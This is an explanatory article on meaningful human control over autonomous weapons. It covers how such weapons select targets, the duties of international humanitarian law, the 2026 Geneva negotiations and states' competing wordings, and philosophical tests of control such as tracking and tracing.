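# Meaningful human control over the use of lethal force

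## What an autonomous weapon is and what the law asks of its user

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Navies and armies have used simple ones for decades, mostly against radars, warships and incoming missiles. Meaningful human control is the standard that people must keep real, not merely nominal, control over attacks with such weapons. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about what the standard requires. They agree more about how these weapons work and which duties the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), already places on the people who use them.

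### One attack, from activation to impact

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target. Israel Aerospace Industries builds it to destroy radars. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) takes it as a model case. The operators choose a search area and launch the munition into it. The Harpy then searches for radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks when it finds a match, without anyone confirming the match first.

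Activation is the point after which the weapon needs no further human action to find and attack targets. A target profile is the set of sensor characteristics that makes the weapon treat something as a target. This weapon's profile consists of the radar signatures in its library. Other weapons use a shape, a heat pattern, a weight or a speed.

At activation, the operator knows the area, the kinds of radar in the munition's library and whatever intelligence the staff has gathered. She does not know which radar the munition will hit, or exactly when and where. If the enemy has four radars in the area, the munition will dive on whichever one transmits when and where its sensors can pick up the signal. She also may not know what will be next to the radar. If the crew moves it from an empty field to a spot beside an apartment block an hour after launch, its emissions will be the same.

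The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, bases its whole legal analysis on this gap in the user's knowledge. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it concludes that the user must judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike that could follow would be lawful, across the entire area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC thinks a person can do that only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

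### Weapons that look similar

A remotely piloted drone may be the same size as a Harpy and carry the same explosive, but a pilot chooses the target and decides to fire. People also make the choice when they fire a guided missile at a selected target, even if the missile steers itself. Some of these missiles fly to fixed coordinates. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions much as the Harpy does, but its crew has picked out a particular radar beforehand. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls such weapons semi-autonomous because they are meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Sari notes that if the crew widens the release settings so that the missile may attack any radar of a given class within a search area, it starts to fall into the same category as the Harpy.

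The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in US Navy service since 1980, defends ships against missiles too fast for a sailor to track and shoot. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. The ICRC counts such guns as autonomous weapons. Unlike the Harpy's user, a sailor watches the system after activation and can cancel or suspend an attack.

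Experts disagree about whether landmines are autonomous weapons. The ICRC calls them unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a sensor or fuse sets them off, and the soldier who lays one cannot know who will step on it or when. Sari objects that a mine does not choose a target. It only reacts to pressure or proximity, without applying criteria to distinguish targets or comparing candidates. Most delegations at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also leave mines out, because states already regulate them in a separate protocol. The label makes little practical difference, but mines are the clearest example of a weapon whose user does not know whom it will strike.

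Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition. Project Maven, a US military programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery for analysts. Habsora, an Israeli system, reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to propose targets. Neither applies force, and a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and an attack. The ICRC and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, treat these tools as a separate subject, although the tools can reduce a person's role to confirming what the software proposed.

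Soldiers and lawyers often sort these cases by the person's place in a "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as the drone pilot does. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop attacks that otherwise go ahead, as on a ship with a Phalanx. With a human out of the loop, a person activates the weapon and afterwards neither approves attacks nor can stop them, as with a mine. An autonomous weapon can have a human on the loop or out of it. The labels describe only the last stage of an attack, so a commander who is out of the loop at impact may still have carefully chosen the area, the hour and the target profile.

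### Identify, select, engage

Engaging a target means applying force to it, and an engagement is one attack by a weapon on one target. Nobody in the Geneva talks has seriously disputed this. Identifying a target means determining that something the sensors have detected belongs to the category the weapon is set to find. Selecting a target means choosing it, rather than another candidate, as the one to attack.

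In practice, selecting a target and identifying it overlap, and delegations argued for years over whether selection includes identification. The ICRC's 2015 definition put searching, detecting, identifying and tracking all under "select". The United Kingdom took a much narrower view in 2018, holding that a gun like the Phalanx detects a target within parameters set by its controller, but does not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On the British reading, a weapon that only searches for what people told it to find might never count as autonomous.

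Sari explains why both sides had a point. In NATO doctrine, selecting a target is a long process of narrowing down. Political leaders decide which kinds of target are open to attack, analysts locate and describe candidates, reviewers check that each is lawful, commanders rank them, and whoever fires must confirm that the object in view is the approved one. A Harpy performs only the last part of this process, finding a specific target of a kind that people chose long before launch. So the useful question about any weapon is how the work is divided between people and machine, and "without human intervention" should not be read to mean that people contributed nothing.

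### The Geneva characterisation

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that works by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report whose paragraph 25 is the closest there is to an agreed definition. Reuters described the text as non-binding in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

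Paragraph 25 covers one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combined system "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without an operator stepping in. The system must be capable of all three functions. An earlier draft said "identify and/or select", which would have covered more weapons because a system could have qualified by doing only one of the two.

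Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he understood it. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals to use such criteria and not adopted them. The Harpy's maker designed it to destroy equipment, but a strike on a radar with its crew inside can kill them, so on the chair's reading the weapon's purpose does not exclude it from the paragraph.

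The chair also addressed the point Britain made in 2018. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified, the paragraph does not cover the weapon they send against it. If they give the system a category and leave it to determine which objects within that category to attack, the paragraph does cover it. One test is what the machine is capable of, and the other is what people did before a particular attack, so it is not obvious whether the paragraph covers a munition that can work in either mode. The chair called the paragraph a working characterisation.

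### What the law asks, and of whom

IHL has no special rules for autonomous weapons as a class, so the general rules on attacks apply. Three of them matter most.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain it when they are wounded, sick or surrendering. An object's status can also change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it goes back to carrying only civilians. A pilot watching the bus may notice the change, but a weapon activated while the soldiers were aboard would need a target profile that registered it.

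Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the two, and the comparison depends on where the target is and who is near it at the time. The Harpy's operator therefore has to take the apartment block into account.

Precautions are the practical steps that the other two rules depend on. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

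The ICRC holds that the operator of an autonomous weapon must complete the legal judgement by the time of activation, because each attack begins then and no person takes part afterwards. Sari disagrees, arguing that verification concerns the actual object the weapon attacks, which is still unknown at activation. He divides the duty to verify into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and identifying the individual object. With the Harpy, people can determine beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, but the munition identifies the individual radar. Sari therefore doubts the ICRC's position that nobody may ever hand part of a legal assessment to a machine.

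His reading fits better with how the weapons work, but it awkwardly leaves part of a legal duty to be performed at a moment when perhaps no person can perform it. The ICRC avoids this problem by asking users to foresee everything, which is realistic for a radar in an empty desert but much less so in a town. The two views are closest when the user can foresee the most.

There is far less disagreement about who owes the duties. The December 2025 draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) places the obligations of IHL on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A munition can neither obey nor break the law. The ICRC likewise rejects describing a weapon as making a "decision", because a person always makes the decision to launch.

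### Legal review of a new weapon

A legal review takes place before any commander has the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a specific treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. For an autonomous weapon, answering these questions involves examining whether the target profile fits only military objectives, how accurately the sensors detect the listed features, how reliable the software is, and how precisely the weapon strikes.

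Reviewers can approve a type of munition, but the commander still has to judge whether a particular launch is lawful, because that depends on where and when it takes place.

The duty to review weapons does not bind all states equally. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded delegates in March that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires reviews. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, stated in September that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. It is also unclear what needs reviewing. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari points out that earlier drafts of the Geneva text used the phrase "functionally integrated" components. That phrase excluded a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The newer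 phrase, "operating together", is looser, and in a network of many sensors the combination that finds a target may differ from one attack to the next. A sensor that is not itself a weapon might then need review because it may send data to one. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old.

### Why people want a human in control

The most common argument for human control is that it is necessary for compliance with the law. The three rules require judgements about particular people and places, whereas a target profile is a general description written in advance. Russia opposes new binding rules, and its delegate saw large advantages in these weapons for reducing harm when states met to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* in September 2026. He still called human control an important element in ensuring compliance, provided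 each state decides on its form. Whether compliance requires human control is therefore partly an empirical question, and the answer could be different for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea and for a drone that hunts vehicles in a city.

A separate concern is that someone should be able to answer for an attack that kills civilians. *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus* raises the question of whether autonomous drones would open an accountability gap. Such a gap would arise if a weapon did something that its operator, commander and designers neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen, so that blaming any of them would be unfair. A written rule that people remain responsible does not close the gap unless those people also have enough control over the weapon, and enough knowledge of it, to deserve the blame.

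The appeal to human dignity does not depend on how well the weapon performs. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Pre 10*, speakers at a conference session on regulation raised dignity and the right to life alongside legal concerns. The argument is that a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a profile, without any human having considered whether to take that life. It has little bearing on a strike against an unmanned radar. Artillery crews also kill people they have never seen or considered individually, so anyone who relies on dignity has to explain what changes when a machine matches the target to a profile.

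## How the standard arose and what each state's wording requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns on weapons law and is named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. In 2013 it published a critique of British policy, objecting that ministers had promised weapons would always remain under human control without explaining what that control involved. The group asked for a commitment to meaningful human control over every individual attack.

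In a memorandum for diplomats that November, the group set out three requirements. The operator and the people planning the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object is being targeted, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that place. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who presses a button whenever a computer indicates a target and knows nothing else about it. The group did not accept that such an operator controls the attack, even though he is in the loop.

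The list is easy to apply to a guided bomb, where one decision leads to one explosion, but harder to apply to a weapon that may strike several times after a single launch. If an "individual attack" means the whole mission, the commander's launch order is the positive action. If it means each strike, somebody has to act before every one, and the weapon is no longer autonomous. Much of the later dispute over wording is about which reading a state will accept.

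### From campaign phrase to guiding principles

The states in the CCW put the subject on their agenda the same year, according to Digital Watch. In 2019 their expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which do not include the phrase "meaningful human control".

Under the eleven principles, IHL applies fully to these weapons, and people must keep responsibility for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Campaigners wanted the word "control", but the states wrote "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Its quality and extent depend on the operational context and the weapon itself. The United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for the Lieber Institute, West Point's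 law-of-war centre. The principles are not binding, and none of them specifies what a commander must do before a particular launch.

They did supply the idea that control may vary with the situation and may be exercised early. By 2025 this idea had become the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the talks, which SIPRI lists as one of the two themes that received the most attention that year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations, among other questions, whether using the phrase amounted to admitting that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target on its own.

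### A drone with an hour to search

The wordings are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a commander learns that enemy armoured vehicles are crossing farmland beside a village. She launches a drone to search the area for an hour and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. Nobody approves its targets after launch. Forty minutes later, families leaving the village on tractors drive into the search area.

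Under a strict reading of Article 36's list, she may not launch the drone on these terms. She knows the area and the mission, but she cannot know at launch why the drone will treat a particular object as a target, because it has not found one yet. Someone would have to see each vehicle and act before each strike.

The ICRC also wants firm limits, but it does not ask for this. Its delegate told the Geneva group in September 2026 that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack (automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). That means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. So the commander could launch if she had restricted the target types, area and time tightly enough to know in advance what the drone might hit.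 With a village next to the search area, an hour is probably too long.

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" gives her more discretion. Canada explained in the same debate that the person's role is to determine what measures are necessary for the effects of an attack to be lawful, and that these measures may be direct or indirect and may come before or during the attack. If the farmland were empty, choosing the area, the hour and the target profile might be enough. With the village there, she would seem to need something more, perhaps a video link or a shorter search. The wording does not specify which, so two careful commanders could choose differently.

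Governments that want a binding rule do not seem to care much which of these two wordings it uses. Mako and Al-Thani count over 70 states that supported a binding standard in one wording or the other in March 2026.

### The American wording

The United States set its own standard in 2012 with Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the department updated in 2023. Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for verification, realistic testing and legal review.

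The level of human input that counts as "appropriate" deliberately varies. Mako and Al-Thani suggest that a defensive system against drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city. They also take the standard to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene and override it when necessary, which goes beyond what the phrase alone demands. For example, if the department judged that choosing the area, the hour and the kind of vehicle was appropriate for open farmland, the commander could use a drone that nobody can call back.

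In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in the draft and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law already requires judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would hold back forces whose enemies ignore them, and that people remain accountable throughout. Its main objection to the majority's wording is that no single threshold can suit both missile defence and a search through a town. This is a fair objection to a rule that somebody must approve every strike, but a much weaker one to "context-appropriate", which is meant to vary with the situation.

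The two sides disagree mainly over whether the commander must be able to act or only has to behave well. In September, Pakistan's delegate described care as a standard of conduct and capacity as an ability to act. Suppose the commander studied the latest intelligence, chose the area sensibly and honestly believed that she would hit only armoured vehicles. She has shown good faith, judgement and care. If the tractors then arrive and she cannot recall the drone, she still meets the American wording, but she has no control over what happens next.

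The United States refused the word "control" in March. By September, according to Pakistan, the American delegation was proposing that people give effect to their judgements "through direct or indirect control", including by measures taken before anyone uses the weapon. Under that wording, a commander could satisfy the requirement before launch.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The deadline fell in September, and the department had not released a new version by late that month, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. The 2023 text was then the latest public version, and it was unclear whether the revision would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

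### China, Russia and Türkiye

China is the major power that uses the campaigners' own phrase. Its delegates insist that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to comply with IHL. But in a 2022 working paper, China limited the weapons it would ban to those with all five of these traits: they are lethal, nobody can intervene, nobody can terminate the attack, their effects are indiscriminate, and they evolve beyond human control. Mako works through the consequences in another Lieber Institute article, *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), and calls the definition remarkably narrow.

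China's proposed ban is narrow. A drone that nobody could call back would fall outside it as long as the drone did not rewrite its own behaviour. China would regulate such a drone by requiring "appropriate" human involvement, and that word is about as flexible as the American one. Mako thinks China's position is better suited to weapons that operate under human supervision than to weapons that need human approval for each strike. China also supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe". In November 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, while China abstained and the United States and Russia voted against it.

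Russia accepts human control as long as each state decides on its form, so a Russian commander would look to her own army's doctrine and orders. If these treat a launch order as sufficient control, an outside investigator has no separate standard of control to judge her by and can apply only the general rules on attacks.

Türkiye accepted the 2026 text and put its own reading of it on record. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the sitting a few hours before adoption, its delegate said that references to "control and human judgment" neither create a legal standard beyond existing IHL nor require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On this reading, the hour, the area and the target type are the mission parameters, and once the commander has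 authorised them, the text does not oblige her to keep watching, although her ordinary duties under IHL remain.

### Reversing the phrase

Türkiye's delegate was right about the word order. The draft the chair circulated in July 2026 still had "human judgment and control". In the final week, which began on 31 August, the chair showed a new version on the screen with the order reversed to "control and human judgment".

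Israel welcomed the change because it had objected to the older phrase, in which the two words together suggest that people must keep control over the system while it operates. It argued that people may exercise judgement in other ways, through the design, the operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom also supported the reversal. It sees human control as only one part of what armed forces need to comply with the law, along with the way they govern their people and equipment.

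Other delegations suspected that the new order changed the meaning, because "human" describes both nouns in "human judgment and control" but need only describe "judgment" in "control and human judgment". Pakistan warned that the new order encourages the idea that a machine could control itself, when it is always people who limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Norway said it had made a major concession by accepting the older phrase. Both were willing to look for a compromise, and Greece accepted the new order because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control.

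The next sentence of the chair's text was more disputed than the phrase. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon would be lawful. Norway thought this too weak, because it could mean that a judgement before activation is always enough. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, and circumstances change. Pakistan pointed out that the word "provided" could let the determination replace control. A state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply, even if it could not control the weapon afterwards. Israel thought the sentence too strong. It denied that IHL requires a human determination for each use, and wanted the paragraph to require only a lawful result.

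Ireland proposed alternative wording, which Norway amended. The amended text would require people to make the necessary judgements and to retain the capacity to carry them out while the weapon operates, including when changed circumstances call for a new assessment. Of the wordings under discussion that week, this one would help the families on the tractors most, because the commander would need some means of stopping or redirecting the drone once she learned about them.

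Singapore objected that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and cannot work in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, only that when the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, the person must be able to apply the result to the system at that moment. Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring intervention everywhere, but it applies poorly to the farmland, where the commander has twenty minutes left and the only obstacle may be that her side sent a drone without a radio link.

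The delegations also disagreed about the list of practical measures that followed, such as limits on target types, duration and area. The ICRC called the measures a minimum baseline and said all of them were required, though the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted them introduced with "can include, where appropriate". Israel's wording would make the list advisory, so if a commander set no limit on duration, an investigator would have to show that she broke some other rule.

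### The last day

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft report dated 3 September, one day before the deadline. The following evening the chair suspended the sitting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline but officially finish on time. The official adoption date is therefore 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. According to an AFP report in the Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the text.

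The main account of the closing hours is a Washington Post investigation, summarised by IANS, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. It reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Neither government responded to the newspaper's requests for comment. Other sources support parts of this account. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, citing two diplomatic sources, that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. According to the UN transcript, Austria told the September preparatory meeting that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes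 at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone.

According to the Post, the two delegations deleted a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Read literally, the review requirement would have made the commander's drone unusable unless someone checked each vehicle. That is stricter than anything in the control paragraphs delegates had debated days earlier, where even the Irish proposal allowed indirect control. The actual clause may have been narrower than the newspaper's paraphrase.

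Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives a longer list of losses, which adds explainability, traceability, and the references to design and development to ethics, predictability and reliability. According to the UN transcript of its statement, Mexico had earlier welcomed the language on predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. The commander's judgement depends on these properties because she can foresee what the drone will do in her hour only if it behaves predictably. An investigator would also need a way to trace what the drone did to work out why it hit a tractor.

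The organisation also reports that the text now refers only to IHL, where it once referred to all international law. When the chair presented the report the following week, he described the text more broadly and spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". This resembles a formula the United States had proposed days before, which Norway had understood to include human rights law where it applies in war. If the chair's summary is accurate, the text was narrowed less than the campaigners feared.

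The report still contains the working characterisation of the weapons, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and measures on responsibility and accountability. It also keeps the requirement of control and human judgment, with some specification of how people exercise them. (The automatic transcript quotes the chair as saying "controlling human judgment", which must be a transcription error.) The chair also mentioned measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement keeps part of what "predictable" was meant to secure, though understanding what a weapon might do is a weaker demand than being able to rely on it.

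According to 凤凰网, several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble the language dropped in Geneva, so the United States seems to have resisted internationally some of what it already required of itself. A government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, unlike an agreed international text, and the United States was rewriting its directive at the time.

### The November mandate

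Support for negotiating a treaty had grown quickly. Judging by the title of Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, 42 states backed a joint statement in September 2025. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The CCW works by consensus, so a majority cannot force a decision.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria had warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and Türkiye had said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards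 a binding instrument.

Under a compromise reached early on Saturday 21 November, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will then recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, drawing on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Most countries favoured a binding agreement, and the United States and Russia opposed one. The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

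Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. She also acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. It noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

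Developing an instrument may differ little in practice from negotiating one, since diplomats will argue over the same paragraphs either way. Leaving the instrument's legal nature open matters more, because it lets states that reject any binding rule take part without conceding anything. The consensus rule will still allow each of them to refuse a protocol when the two years are up.

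## Philosophical tests of meaningful control, in weapons and in other AI systems

Delegations in Geneva can agree on a phrase without agreeing on what control is. Philosophers and specialists in human-machine interaction have tried to work that out, and several of them begin with the kind of operator the campaign group Article 36 wanted to rule out, one who presses a button on cue. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb comes on, and who would do the same if the target were a hospital.

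Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why a person who presses a button when a bulb lights up may lack meaningful control. He may have no influence over the parts of the process that matter most morally, such as what makes the bulb light up. He may have too little information, be unable to respond well under pressure, or misjudge what the machine can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity as well as a causal contribution, so convicting him for pressing the button would be unfair and difficult.

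### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the debate about free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes explain it, provided she had what they call guidance control. First, the process in her that led to the action must be responsive to reasons, so that if she had a strong reason to act differently, she would recognise it and act on it in a good range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street but cannot make himself go outside to help does not meet this condition. Second, the process must be her own, which excludes brainwashing and manipulation. She makes it her own by seeing that her choices affect the world and that other people may react morally to her because of them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted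 the coin as her method and cannot blame it for the result.

The 2018 account takes the conditions Fischer and Ravizza developed for a single mind and applies them to a larger process made up of the weapon, its interface, the operators and the commanders.

The first part becomes the tracking condition, which requires the whole system to respond demonstrably and verifiably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the effect. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan sees the winning point of a final on television and concludes that Federer is champion. He did win, but rain had interrupted the match and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, which Federer had also won. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she would have believed the same thing if he had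 lost this year. Nozick would say that her belief does not track the truth, so she does not know that Federer is champion.

The test for a weapon is how it would have responded if the facts had been different. If children had been at the target, the system should have detected them and the attack should have stopped. If there had been none, it should not have reported any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that real sensors are probabilistic, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given use.

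An image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake fails the condition, because it was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A classifier that also got the snowy husky and a wolf on green grass right would meet the condition. A naval gun that fires only at objects approaching the ship at missile speed over open sea comes fairly close to meeting it, because few things that a captain would want to spare behave like that. The 2018 article's example of a military failure is less reliable as history. It describes a British Goalkeeper gun that mistook an Argentine Exocet for a friendly missile in the Falklands War, but the Royal Navy only fitted Goalkeeper after that war.

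The second part becomes the tracing condition, which allows responsibility to rest on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. With a weapon, somebody else may have made the earlier choice. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must therefore understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

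The use of collision-avoidance systems in airliners meets the condition. These systems can steer an aircraft away from another in a split second, and pilots normally defer to them. A pilot can find out before the flight how the system works and when he may override it. If he neglects to check and is then locked into a manoeuvre he ought to have prevented, his responsibility traces back to that neglect. Responsibility traces back to the designers if they made checking impossible.

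A weapon can fail the condition even when everyone means well. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The weapon is not under meaningful human control, because no individual both understands it and accepts responsibility for its use, as the condition requires.

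### Three other tests

Horowitz and Scharre started from practice, asking what accepted uses of existing weapons have in common. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and knows about it only through sensors and computers. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles under human supervision, without anyone approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre found three common elements: the people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure they act lawfully; and the weapon is properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained.

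This keeps the standard realistic, but present practice then meets it almost by definition, so the elements are of little help to anyone who suspects that present practice is too lax. CNAS (2015), the think tank where both men worked, presented the points to the Geneva meeting that April as an account of how people control weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

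The operator's psychology plays a much larger part in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018). Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics unconnected with the Red Cross. He distinguishes fast, automatic reasoning from slow deliberation and thinks choosing targets requires deliberation. Automatic reasoning fills gaps with a plausible story, so an operator may mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. It also tends to accept whatever a computer suggests, and he cites an experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles as evidence. He therefore sorts weapons into five levels by what is left for the person to do.

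Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, use a slightly modified version of these levels but reject the idea that one of them suits every weapon. They want human control to stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, keep somebody criminally responsible, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The two highest levels apply by default, and states would agree on exceptions as if-then rules. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects in a predictable setting, a person who supervises and can abort is enough. Loitering, learning and swarming are reasons for stricter control.

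| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict | Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal | Default |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that software proposes | Acceptable if the person has time and attention to deliberate | Default |
| 3 | Must approve a target that software has selected | Unacceptable | Possible if planners chose the target beforehand, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
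| 4 | Can only veto or abort an attack that otherwise goes ahead | Unacceptable | Possible for purely defensive weapons used against objects |
| 5 | Plays no part after activation | Unacceptable | Excluded, unless limits on time and area are so tight that each strike still reflects a person's choice |

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the British missile Brimstone as a borderline case. An early version searched for targets on its own inside a box that the operator had drawn. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let crews select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as a sign that even such limited autonomy in attack was controversial among the people who used it.

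### Six seconds to approve a strike

Suppose the drone that searches farmland beside a village for armoured vehicles now has a radio link and must wait for an operator's approval before attacking. When it finds a vehicle, the operator sees a close-up still picture, the label "armoured vehicle" and a position on the map near the village. She approves after six seconds. She has trained on the system, and her briefing that morning said that the families had left.

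She is probably in control by Horowitz and Scharre's elements. She has six seconds, about as long as the fighter pilot gets, and she can rely on her briefing and training as well as the picture. Without the briefing and training, she would be in much the same position as the man with the light bulb.

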